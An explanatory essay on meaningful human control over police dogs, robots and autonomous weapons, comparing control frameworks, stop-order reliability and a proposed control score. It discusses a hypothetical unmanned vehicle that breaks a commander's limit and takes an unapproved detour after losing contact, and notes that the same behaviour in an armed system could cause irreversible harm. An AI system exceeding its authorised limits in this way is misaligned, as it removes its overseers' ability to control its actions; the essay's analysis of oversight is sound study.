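# Meaningful human control over semi-autonomous robots, weapons and dogs that use force

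## Which parts of a decision to use force can be handed to a machine or an animal?

Police forces, armies and security firms use dogs, robots and weapons that carry out part of a use of force on their own. A police dog searches a building by scent and bites the person it finds. Some missiles locate their target aircraft only after the pilot has fired. A semi-autonomous system is a machine or trained animal that does part of a task by its own perception and choice while a person decides other parts. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a person intervening in those steps. Most of the debate about such weapons concerns war, although Human Rights Watch, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), expects police to use them too. Much of that debate is about "meaningful human control", the demand that people have enough knowledge of a use of force,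 and enough time, power and responsibility, for it to count as their decision.

Dogs are the oldest case. The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Weapons* (2017) dates their first recorded wartime use to about 600 BC, when King Alyattes set his dogs on invaders in Anatolia. In *Limits of Analogy*, the legal scholar Crootof (2018) compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals, and found animals in many ways the closest match. Both act independently and sometimes unpredictably, and neither can be taught the law of war or convicted of breaking it. Armies train animals at length to temper their independence, and limit when they use them because they can be unpredictable. Crootof notes that the comparison fails where control is concerned, because a dog keeps some independence whatever its handler does, whereas a programmer can rewrite a weapon's algorithm and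 a commander can run the weapon in a mode that leaves it no choice of target.

### One use of force, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a man whom police suspect of armed robbery has run into a dark warehouse at night and hidden. The police don't know that a cleaner is also inside. They can send in a dog off the leash, a teleoperated robot that an operator steers and fires by remote control, or a robot that picks its own target, the police counterpart of an autonomous weapon.

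Someone or something has to detect a person, judge whether that person is dangerous enough to justify force (the threat judgement), select that person as the target, authorise the force, apply it, stop it, and account for it afterwards.

| Step | Dog off the leash | Teleoperated robot | Robot that picks its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Dog, mostly by scent | Operator, through the camera | Sensors and software |
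| Judge the threat | Handler, about the suspect, before the release | Operator, about the person on the screen | Software, by matching a stored profile |
| Select the target | Dog | Operator | Software |
| Authorise | Handler, by letting the dog go | Operator or commander, with the person in view | Whoever switches the robot on |
| Apply force | Dog | Robot, when the operator triggers it | Robot |
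| Stop | Handler gives the command, dog lets go | Operator | Operator's order or a programmed rule |
| Account for it | Handler and police force | Operator and police force | Disputed among those who built, approved and sent it |

The dog's column has a gap. The handler judges whether a particular man is a threat, but the dog bites whoever it finds, and if it finds the cleaner, nobody has judged whether the cleaner is a threat. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats a very similar gap as the core problem with autonomous weapons, which is that the user does not know or choose the specific target, or the time and place of the resulting force. The study is about machines in war, but its description fits a loose dog in a dark building almost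 as well.

Selection can also go wrong when everyone agrees on who the enemy is. Crootof recounts that in the Second World War, Soviet trainers taught dogs to carry explosives under German tanks but practised on their own tanks, which ran on diesel, while German tanks ran on petrol. On the battlefield, the dogs sought out the familiar smell of the Soviet tanks, although the soldiers who released them had authorised an attack on German ones.

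Engineers have divided tasks between people and machines for decades. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes four classes of function that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each can be automated independently of the others, to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper also warns that automation changes the human's remaining work and can add new demands for coordination. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested twelve professional pilots in a simulator, varying only how the targeting task was split between pilot and computer. In one condition the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon; in another the computer did all the targeting. The pilots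 always tracked by hand, but they tracked less accurately when they also had to do all the targeting, which suggests that handing one step to a machine can affect how well people do the steps they keep.

The division of control between operator and robot can also change during a job. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari describe a range that runs from teleoperation, through remote control with automatic help such as collision avoidance, to supervised autonomy and then "executive control", where the operator sets a goal and the robot works out how to achieve it. One robot can sit at different points on that range for different tasks. A robot that patrols a car park unsupervised might still need an officer to control it directly for any task involving force, and a buyer who asks only whether the robot is "autonomous" will not learn which tasks need an officer.

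### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually describe human control by the human's position relative to "the loop", meaning the decision-making process. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase in a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Later writers added a middle category. Under Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions, a weapon has a human in the loop if it selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. The human is on the loop if an operator oversees the weapon's actions and can override them, and out of the loop if the weapon acts without human input or interaction.

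All three labels fit the same handler and dog in the warehouse, depending on which part of the search the loop covers. If it covers the whole search, the handler is in the loop, because nothing happens until she unclips the leash. If it covers only the bite, she is on the loop as long as the dog can hear her, and out of the loop once the dog has gone behind a wall of pallets and out of earshot.

With missiles, too, it can be unclear whether a person is in the loop. A British training card, Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot identifies a radar track as hostile and launches. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and steers itself to the hit. The pilot is in the loop only if the loop ends at the launch rather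 than at the explosion. Reitinger, in *Warfare*, classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its area as out of the loop, since it selects and engages targets by itself once it is on, even though its off switch makes the commander appear to be on the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general whom DiNapoli cites, would count even a human who gives the initial order as out of the loop, a usage that would also cover every handler who releases a dog.

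DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, also objects that "in the loop" and "on the loop" set no minimum for what the person contributes, which seems the more serious complaint. His example is C-RAM, an American system that detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and shoots them down with 20-millimetre shells. A human operator certifies each target, but in a window so short that a former operator described it as nearing the limits of human reaction. That operator is in the loop, but so is a person who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. Leins points out in *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* that being on the loop will almost certainly not, by itself, enable anyone to pause, question and stop the machine.

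The vocabulary also draws attention to the operator and away from the designer, which matters when someone has to account for what happened. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The US Navy blamed the crew, who were fully in the loop. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

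US defence policy does not require a human in the loop and never has, according to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024). The training card lists one exception in US defence strategy and policy, a 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop for decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. American defence officials nonetheless keep assuring audiences that policy has a general requirement.

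### The steps in dispute

The sharpest disagreement is over the threat judgement. Boulanin and colleagues found two camps among the experts at their 2019 workshop. One holds that the only limit is technical, so as machines improve, users can hand them more of the task and exercise less control during an attack. The other holds that the rules in the law of war are addressed to people, so people must make the judgements however good the machines become. The second camp's best example is proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. An autonomous weapon works by comparing sensor readings with a stored profile, and it is hard to see which reading would settle whether the harm is excessive. A police officer deciding whether to send a dog at a crouching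 person or shoot them applies different law but makes much the same kind of judgement.

Unlike the earlier steps, accounting for the force afterwards cannot be handed to a machine or animal at all. Governments discussing autonomous weapons at the UN agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines. Medieval courts tried animals, and one dog went to prison for a year, but modern law has no equivalent. Crootof worries that nobody may then be responsible, because no one can be convicted under existing international criminal law if the person who deployed the weapon neither intended nor foresaw the harm.

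### Four forms of human control

The two camps agree more on practice than on theory. Both accept that users should control how, where and for how long a weapon operates, control its surroundings, and be able to supervise it and intervene. Such measures fall into four groups according to when they take effect.

People can set some limits beforehand. Police at a warehouse, for example, can shout a warning and wait for anyone innocent to walk out. They can keep a dog on a long line, confine a robot to one floor, or give the robot nothing more dangerous than a loudspeaker.

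Authorisation is a person's order or permission that must come before force, and its value depends on what that person knows when giving it. A teleoperator authorises force against someone visible on a screen, while a dog handler authorises it against whoever turns out to be there. Boulanin and colleagues argue that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, because from that moment anyone in the area who fits the target profile is in danger. This reasoning carries over well to unclipping a dog's leash. On another view, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. If activation is the right moment, the permission given then has to be good enough to cover everything that follows.

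A stop order tells the machine or animal to stop using force or not to start. It is the only one of the four that can be based on information that arrives after the release.

A machine or dog also has a default behaviour for when it loses contact with the person controlling it. In a remote machine this is called lost-link behaviour, and programmers can make the machine halt, hold its fire or return. A dog's default depends on its training. One trained to bite and hold keeps its grip until someone releases it, so the force continues if the dog hears no command.

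Limits and defaults work even when nobody notices that anything is wrong. A stop order is useless without someone who does.

### When a stop order prevents a wrongful use of force

Suppose the dog, or the self-targeting robot, has found the cleaner. A stop order prevents the harm only if five things happen:

1. The handler or operator notices the error.
2. She chooses to stop the action.
3. The order arrives, as sound or as a radio signal.
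4. It arrives in time. After the first bite or shot it can only shorten the harm.
5. The dog or robot obeys.

The chance that all five happen is a product of conditional probabilities. Write $N$ for noticing, $C$ for choosing to stop, $A$ for arrival, $T$ for arrival in time and $O$ for obedience:

$$P(\text{prevented}) = P(N)\cdot P(C\mid N)\cdot P(A\mid N,C)\cdot P(T\mid N,C,A)\cdot P(O\mid N,C,A,T)$$

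If each of the five factors is 0.9, the order works about 59% of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). These numbers are illustrative, not measured. To reach 90% overall, each factor would have to be about 0.98. The product can also never exceed its smallest factor. With four factors at 0.99 and one at 0.5, the order works 48% of the time, and a better radio would barely help if the weak factor is noticing.

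The formula does not assume that the five events are independent, but it needs conditional probabilities, which are easy to get wrong. A dog's obedience rate on a training field can overstate how often it obeys in the dark with a stranger in front of it. An estimate can also be too low. A handler close enough to see that the dog has found the wrong person is probably close enough for the dog to hear her, so once she has noticed the mistake, the chance that her command reaches the dog may be higher than the average for the whole building.

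The same arithmetic gives a rough comparison between stop orders and limits set beforehand. If 20 of every 1,000 searches led the dog or robot to the wrong person (another invented figure), a stop order that works 59% of the time would leave about 8 of those 20 people harmed. If a warning and a wait at the door halved the number of wrong encounters, 10 people would be harmed without a stop order, and about 4 if the police used both.

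## What makes human control meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group, which used it in a 2013 report on the UK government's thinking about autonomous weapons. It was already a major theme in May 2014, when governments first discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists Article 36's three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, and what the weapon will do there. A person must start the attack by a positive act. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

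*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 for the UN talks of April 2016, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not have control in any sense that matters.

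Few people in the debate reject either premise, but the two leave many cases undecided. The handler who unclips a dog outside the warehouse has some control, and she understands far more than someone who presses a button when a light comes on. Neither premise settles whether she has enough control over the bite.

### What the person has to know

Roff and Moyes name four elements that increase human control:

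- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

They don't claim that the list is complete, and they say that where to draw the line is a political choice.

A dog that bites whoever it finds is in one sense very predictable, but police who don't know who is in the building can't predict whom it will bite. Roff and Moyes argue that predictability depends on the setting as well as the technology. In general, a commander can predict less as the area grows, the operation lasts longer and the surroundings become more complex. So a handler has much more control over the same dog in one locked office than in the whole warehouse. The dog does worst on transparency, which for Roff and Moyes includes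 being able to query a system about the reasoning behind its actions, whereas a robot might at least keep a log.

Roff compares advanced autonomous weapons with the marine mammals that navies use to detect divers and locate mines. If such an animal does harm, its operator or commander may be guilty of dereliction of duty for failing to train or care for it properly. The same reasoning applies easily enough to police dogs, but it only covers bad training. If a dog does exactly what its trainers taught it and bites a bystander, such as a cleaner, the fault lies in the decision to send it in.

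Roff and Moyes also specify that people must control each individual attack. A general who orders a campaign does not control the attacks within it just by giving that order, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. They worry that "attack" can be interpreted too broadly, because the law of war lets one attack include several targets and sets no practical limit on how far apart they may be or how long the attack may last. An army could therefore apply a single human decision to a large area for many hours and still say that a human had decided on the attack. In the warehouse, the same problem is whether unclipping the leash authorises one bite or every bite until the handler has the dog back. If the dog bites the cleaner and then finds the suspect, Roff and Moyes's reasoning seems to require a new human decision in between.

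Horowitz and Scharre instead start with weapons that armed forces already use without much controversy. A fighter pilot shooting at a target beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, and knows only what sensors and computers show. Soldiers entering a room may have a fraction of a second to decide. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles or rockets without a person pressing a button for each one. Horowitz and Scharre judge that people have meaningful control in all these cases, and they identify three components of that control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. The weapon has been properly designed and tested, and its operators have been properly trained.

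A definition of meaningful control based on present practice will tend to justify that practice. Horowitz and Scharre argue that governments would never adopt a definition that outlawed accepted weapons, which is probably true but doesn't show that people control those weapons well. Their better argument is that a definition describing control that has hardly ever existed in war can't be used to identify what is new about autonomy. That argument is weaker for police, who, unlike fighter pilots, can often wait, for example outside a building.

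The operator of the teleoperated robot meets all three conditions if the camera shows enough. The difficult condition for the handler is information. Horowitz and Scharre let people rely on others' decisions, so long as they don't trust them blindly. If the owner has told the police that the building is empty, the handler can arguably rely on that, and the owner is responsible for that statement. If nobody has asked the owner, it is hard to see how the handler knows enough to judge the release lawful. On this account, the handler's meaningful control could depend on someone phoning the owner before the dog goes in.

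### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that lawmakers and engineers need a theory of what the phrase means before they can derive rules or designs from it. They take theirs from the philosophy of free will, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are morally responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. For a person to have guidance control, the process leading to the action must respond to reasons, so that in a good range of circumstances a strong reason against acting would have prevented the action. The process must also be the person's own, meaning roughly that she sees its effects in the world and accepts that others may blame her for it, as they may if she settles an important matter by tossing a coin.

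Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon or robot as part of the process through which people act. They derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control from this view.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Following Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, they test this by asking what the system would do if the facts were different. In the warehouse, the police have a reason to use force on the armed suspect and no reason to use it on anyone else, so the test has two parts:

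1. If the person inside were the suspect, the dog or robot would use force.
2. If the person inside were someone else, it would not.

A dog that bites whoever it finds passes the first part but fails the second. It fails even if the suspect is alone in the building and it bites the right man, because it would also have bitten a cleaner. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the problem with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very successfully by checking for snow in the background. A robot with a stored profile of an armed man might likewise be responding to any long object in a person's hands, including a mop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability, short of perfection, for each purpose.

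**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two requirements. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will use it responsibly, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets both requirements, and there is a responsibility gap even though no one meant any harm.

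The handler does well on tracing if she knows her dog and knows she will have to answer for the bite. An officer who switches on a self-targeting robot after a short course from the manufacturer may be in the position of those commanders. Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice, as it does for a drunk driver who chose to drink knowing he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to airline pilots, who should check beforehand whether the cockpit systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. By the same reasoning, a handler who sends a dog where she can neither see nor hear it is responsible for being unable to correct it.

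Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say that this attack meets both conditions, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and responsibility clearly leads back to the commander. By that reasoning, the same dog in the same building tracks the reasons of an officer who doesn't care whom it bites better than those of an officer who does. They accept that meaningful human control doesn't make an action right, and they leave open whose reasons count as relevant. One could avoid this odd result by saying that the relevant reasons are the law's rather than the officer's, but then people who disagree about what the law should require will also disagree about who has control.

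### Must someone be able to stop it?

The accounts disagree most clearly over whether meaningful control requires a stop order. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Horowitz and Scharre quote at length, proposed three minimum standards for meaningful control, the third of which makes a stop order necessary. The commander must be fully aware of the target area and able to react to changes there, someone must have time to deliberate about the target, and there must be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

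Horowitz and Scharre reject the requirement that a human be able to stop a weapon after launching it. Commanders could not abort or retarget a projectile in flight until advanced modern weapons made this possible, so the requirement would imply that slingers and archers never controlled their weapons.

This argument works well for stones because the slinger picks the target before letting go. A dog or a self-targeting robot picks its target after release, so the long history of projectiles that nobody could recall doesn't show that nobody needs to recall a dog. Horowitz and Scharre do give examples of weapons that pick targets after activation, the defensive systems against missiles and rockets, but their explanation of how people control these systems includes a human supervisor who can turn them off. Their evidence therefore fits a narrower rule, that people can do without a stop order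 when they have fixed the target before release.

Roff and Moyes fall somewhere in between. They want a feature that allows timely intervention, but "another system, process, or human" may intervene, and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. No person can intervene in picoseconds, so an automatic cut-out must sometimes be acceptable. Yet they also write that the key is to ensure that people can act and intervene. The two statements are consistent if people must be able to intervene somewhere in the process, while a machine may handle events too fast for them. A robot that automatically froze on finding a second person in the warehouse might then be acceptable, provided that a person had chosen that rule and would answer for it.

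Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require control to be close in time or place. In principle, a system could satisfy tracking and tracing without a stop order. But they conclude that the robots of their day would not be under meaningful human control if they could start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment, because the robots could not tell civilians who had joined the fighting from those who had not. A stop order makes up for poor tracking by letting a person draw the distinction that the machine can't. Another remedy is to simplify the environment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists could stay under control if it had its own lane. A shouted warning and a wait at the warehouse door simplify the dog's task in the same way.

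In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people must keep three roles whatever the weapon. A person must be a "fail-safe actor" who acts as a safeguard when the weapon goes wrong, an "accountability attractor" who answers for the result, and a "moral agency enactor" who is the moral agent behind the decision to use force. They reject a single standard of control because the amount these roles require varies with the weapon and its use. A system that shoots down rockets raises fewer concerns than Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to attack, during which time civilians may enter the area. Because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the higher levels of control by default. States could lower the level for a particular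 weapon and use only by international agreement, and only if people still filled all three roles.

The three roles closely match three concerns that Horowitz and Scharre say a definition must address: controllability, accountability and moral responsibility. The two accounts differ over what keeps a weapon controllable. Horowitz and Scharre rely mainly on design, testing and training, all of which happen before anyone uses it. Amoroso and Tamburrini rely on a person to act as a safeguard. In the warehouse, someone watching the teleoperated robot's camera can do this by not firing. The handler can't do that once the dog is loose, so she seems to need either a stop order that works or limits strict enough to make one unnecessary. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, the self-targeting robot would start under the strictest control, and its supporters would have to justify anything looser.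 Since the proposal relies on agreements between states, a police version would need some other body to approve the exceptions.

In all of these accounts, a supervisor has to know what the machine is doing, so being able to order it to stop is not enough. Experiments are needed to measure how often well-informed supervisors catch a machine's mistakes.

### Is the phrase too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a definition "meaningful human control" is an "empty platitude", which seems to settle the argument but leaves people to argue about what "meaningful" means. Ten years later, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still find no universally accepted definition, and they report that the United States has criticised the term as subjective. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also tries to resolve an ambiguity, to make the tracking and tracing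 framework easier for designers to use.

Roff and Moyes reply that critics focus on the wrong word. "Meaningful" signals that governments still have to work out what form of control is necessary, and Article 36 was willing to say "appropriate" or "necessary" instead. Amoroso and Tamburrini see some advantage in the ambiguity, because it helps governments that disagree keep negotiating. Asking how much control people should have over weapons in general also lets governments avoid arguing about what an autonomous weapon is. British doctrine used to reserve the word "autonomous" for machines that understand higher-level intent, which neither exist nor seem close, while the American definition is broad enough that it arguably includes landmines.

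These are decent replies to the charge of vagueness, but people make some incompatible demands in the name of meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one such conflict. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a human operator must decide to start each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda holds that no operator needs to take part at that stage, as long as commanders have properly followed targeting procedures such as NATO's. If commanders follow the procedures and send a weapon that later attacks with no operator involved, Roorda would consider it under meaningful human control and Asaro would disagree. Both men could support a treaty that required "meaningful human control" without defining it, each believing that it required what he wanted.

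Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be distant, but deny that following a procedure guarantees it, because a procedure can require a general to understand a weapon without ensuring that she does. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what the general would have to consider before each deployment, including whether enemies could tamper with the software and whether her staff could shut the weapon down at once.

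Some of the incompatibility also disappears once it is clear which problem each demand is meant to solve. A signed authorisation helps to establish who is accountable, but does nothing about a malfunction an hour later. Someone can consistently ask for a stop order as well, which may deal with the malfunction but leave it unclear who is to blame for the original decision. Asaro and Roorda still disagree about whether an earlier decision can ever replace one made at the time.

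### Command instead of control

Another objection is that control defeats the purpose of building autonomous machines. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call it paradoxical to deploy such machines and then restrict them so that a person can always supervise and intervene. They point out that constant supervision slows down a machine whose advantage is speed and needs a constant data link, which an enemy can jam. They would replace control with "meaningful human command", modelled on the way many Western armies say they treat subordinate officers. The commander states the mission's purpose, the limits and the result wanted, and the subordinate, human or machine, decides how to achieve it.

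Their only worked example is fictional and does not involve a weapon. A commander orders an unmanned vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly covered one and tells it to put concealment ahead of speed. It must report if its risk of detection rises above a set level, and notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. The track is dustier than expected, so the vehicle slows down, adding 2 or 3%, and reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message hasn't got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news while the vehicle is on the detour, and approves.

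Loosening the limits when nobody can be consulted seems sensible for an ambulance. Waiting by the tree for a radio signal could have killed the soldier, and the vehicle could have turned round if the commander had disliked the detour. If the vehicle carried a gun, though, and the limit were a rule about whom it may shoot, the same behaviour could lead to a shooting that the commander couldn't undo afterwards. In the warehouse, a robot that found an unexpected person and lost its radio link would have to hold still instead.

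The objection also seems unlikely to apply to most of the accounts it is meant to replace. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system's actions together with the ability to intervene, which is close to the 2014 standards from the robot arms control committee. Horowitz and Scharre, by contrast, accept missiles that nobody can recall, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept control at a distance. Both pairs could describe the commander's instructions to the vehicle as control exercised beforehand.

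Researchers still disagree about who has to decide what. Hepworth and colleagues would let a machine break its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. If the mission included attacks, this would conflict with Roff and Moyes, who say a weapon needs a new human order before each attack. Hepworth and colleagues also say that a chain of human responsibility always leads up to the deployment of such a system, and they would ensure accountability at the level of the whole military unit. Tracing is stricter, because it requires an individual in the chain to understand the machine and know that its actions will count as their own.

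Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with a subordinate officer. Command of this kind depends on mutual trust, and they agree that a machine cannot trust anyone. They think the commander's confidence in the machine may be enough. But they also imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its algorithm, and soldiers who come to treat it like the platoon's dog. Confidence that develops this way does not help a commander predict what the vehicle will do next.

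### A score for control

If control is a matter of degree, it is tempting to measure it. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a score for cyber weapons that choose their own targets and actions once a state has deployed them. They grade each weapon from 0 to 1 on five questions: how well the state understands it, how well it can predict the targets, whether someone can override it, how much time there is to intervene, and whether anyone can audit it afterwards. The score is a weighted sum:

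$$\text{score} = 0.25\,U + 0.25\,P + 0.30\,O + 0.10\,T + 0.10\,A$$

Override has the largest weight, partly because the EU's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems. Nayak and colleagues call the weights illustrative, and they found no published study that had asked experts for such weights.

To pass, a weapon has to reach a threshold that depends on the target. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the most civilian-looking of the possible targets really is civilian. Let $R$ be the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which they set at 15, a figure that no court has adopted. They then imagine a weapon that is only just acceptable, with a grade of $\pi$ on four of the parts and $1 - 1/R \approx 0.93$ on override. Its total is the threshold:

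$$\text{threshold} = 0.7\,\pi + 0.3\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{R}\right)$$

For $\pi = 0.85$ this comes to 0.875, and for wholly civilian targets to 0.98. Nayak and colleagues stipulate the link between the ratio $R$ and the grade for override, and it isn't obvious why $R$ should determine the grade.

A weighted sum is flawed because a high grade on one part can make up for a low grade on another. The last two columns below show hypothetical weapons, each with full marks on every part but one.

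| Part | Weight | Minimum when π = 0.85 | Nobody can abort it | Abort works, but there is no time to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Override | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0 | 1 |
| Time | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| Audit | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **0.875** | **0.70** | **0.90** |

A weapon that nobody can abort still scores 0.70. This is below the threshold of 0.875, but the threshold falls as the targets become less likely to be civilian, and it drops under 0.70 when $\pi$ is below 0.6. The weapon then passes on its total score, although up to six in ten targets of the most civilian-looking kind could be civilian. The weapon in the last column is arguably worse, because it passes even at $\pi = 0.85$. It has a perfect abort button, but its actions become irreversible as soon as anyone can see them. A zero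 for timing removes a tenth of the marks here, whereas in the warehouse calculation it makes the whole stop order useless because the chances are multiplied.

Nayak and colleagues recognize this problem. In their example, a weapon gets 0.60 for override and full marks on every other part. Its total is 0.88, which passes, so they conclude that a weapon must also meet a minimum for each part. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that no part "can be traded away for a higher total". This is true only in the sense that lowering a grade never raises the total by itself. Higher grades on other parts can still make up for the loss, as their example shows.

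They applied the score to eleven cyber operations that governments or security firms have attributed to states. The operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66, and all of them fell below the minimum on all five parts when $\pi = 0.85$, so their failure does not depend on how the parts are weighted. The only system to pass, at 0.91, was an imaginary defensive one with a kill switch and regular review by legislators. When Nayak and colleagues had a language model grade the same cases in three separate runs, the imaginary system scored between 0.80 and 0.82 and failed each time. The scheme looks fairly good at identifying weapons that are badly out of control, but nobody has yet shown that it can reliably recognise one that is under control.

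Nayak and colleagues draft a treaty clause that makes a state responsible for the harm its autonomous cyber weapon does within the limits the state authorised. The state can escape responsibility by proving that the weapon's total score exceeded the threshold when it was deployed, and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. The clause doesn't mention the separate minimums, so a weapon with no abort at all could meet the first condition, provided that $\pi$ was below 0.6. The second condition would apply when the weapon acted outside its limits, which is when someone would most need to stop it.

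## Who decides whom a police or military dog bites?

A police handler has to make most of the threat judgement before the dog has found anyone. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American research body for police leaders, says in its *Guidance on Policies and Practices for Patrol Canines* (2020) that handlers are accountable for any force that results from using their dogs. A handler must be sure that force would be justified before taking a dog off the lead.

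### From the checks to the bite

The Forum reproduces a checklist from the Washington, DC police. Officers first establish how serious the offence is, how old the suspect is and whether he may be armed. They clear innocent people from the area. They also ask the owner, or failing that the neighbours, whether anyone else could be inside, and whether that person might be deaf or speak another language. At the warehouse, a phone call to the owner could reveal that the cleaner is inside.

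Officers then give a warning. Police in Nashville announce that anyone inside should come out, or a dog will find them and may bite. Police in Prince George's County, Maryland, play a recording in English and Spanish through the patrol car's loudspeaker. The Forum wants officers to allow ample time for surrender and to repeat the warning when the search moves to a new area.

*Suspect apprehension bite issues* describes how released dogs sometimes range out of their handlers' sight and have to deal with the suspect alone, though usually only for seconds. A bite-and-hold dog then bites the person it finds, and getting it to let go can take longer than the handler wants.

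Some forces let handlers release dogs only on certain types of suspect. Seattle's police list nine felonies and two domestic violence misdemeanours for which a handler may use a dog. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Special Enforcement Bureau Tactical Canine Deployment* policy normally requires that a search for someone wanted only for stealing a vehicle be for an adult who was driving it, not a known passenger. This is a sensible limit on searches, but a dog can't tell by smell who was driving, so if driver and passenger have run into the same yard, the rule doesn't control which of them the dog bites.

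Military police have worked under similar limits. A 1993 US Army regulation on the use of force, AR 190-14, listed working dogs after the club and before any threat of deadly force. This ranking helps a soldier decide when using a dog is proportionate, but it doesn't help the dog tell a thief from a mechanic working late.

### Bystanders and people who surrender

In February 2025, a Calgary officer with ten years in the canine unit sent his dog after a man running from police. According to Global News' *Calgary officer cleared after police dog mistakenly takes down nine-year-old girl*, the handler lost sight of the dog and could no longer give it commands. The suspect turned across a backyard, but the dog ran straight through an open gate and across an alley, into a green space where a nine-year-old girl was walking home with a friend. The dog ran past her at first, but when she began to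 run the other way, it turned round, bit her backpack and hair, and bit her leg after she fell.

The handler had expected to hear the suspect struggling or screaming, and was surprised when he heard neither. Then a police helicopter crew radioed him that the dog was in a field with children. So for most of the incident he didn't meet the first condition for a useful stop order, which is noticing the error. Alberta's police watchdog cleared him of any offence because he hadn't known about the open gate or the green space.

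Dogs can sometimes pick out an individual. In a court brief, the United States Police Canine Association (2018) describes a dog that tracked a burglary suspect home using the scent on a bicycle he had left behind. But a person had to work out that the bicycle belonged to the burglar. The dog can match a scent to a person, but someone else has to judge whether that person is dangerous.

A bite-and-hold dog will bite on command even if the suspect is surrendering, so a person has to notice the surrender and hold the dog back. Handlers don't always do that. The Salt Lake Tribune's *When police dogs attack* (2021) describes police video of a 14-year-old burglary suspect with his hands in the air. An officer pulled him off a counter, then ordered a dog to bite him. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Canines* recounts a case in Ohio in which a state trooper shouted repeatedly at a handler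 not to release his dog on a truck driver with raised hands, but the handler released it.

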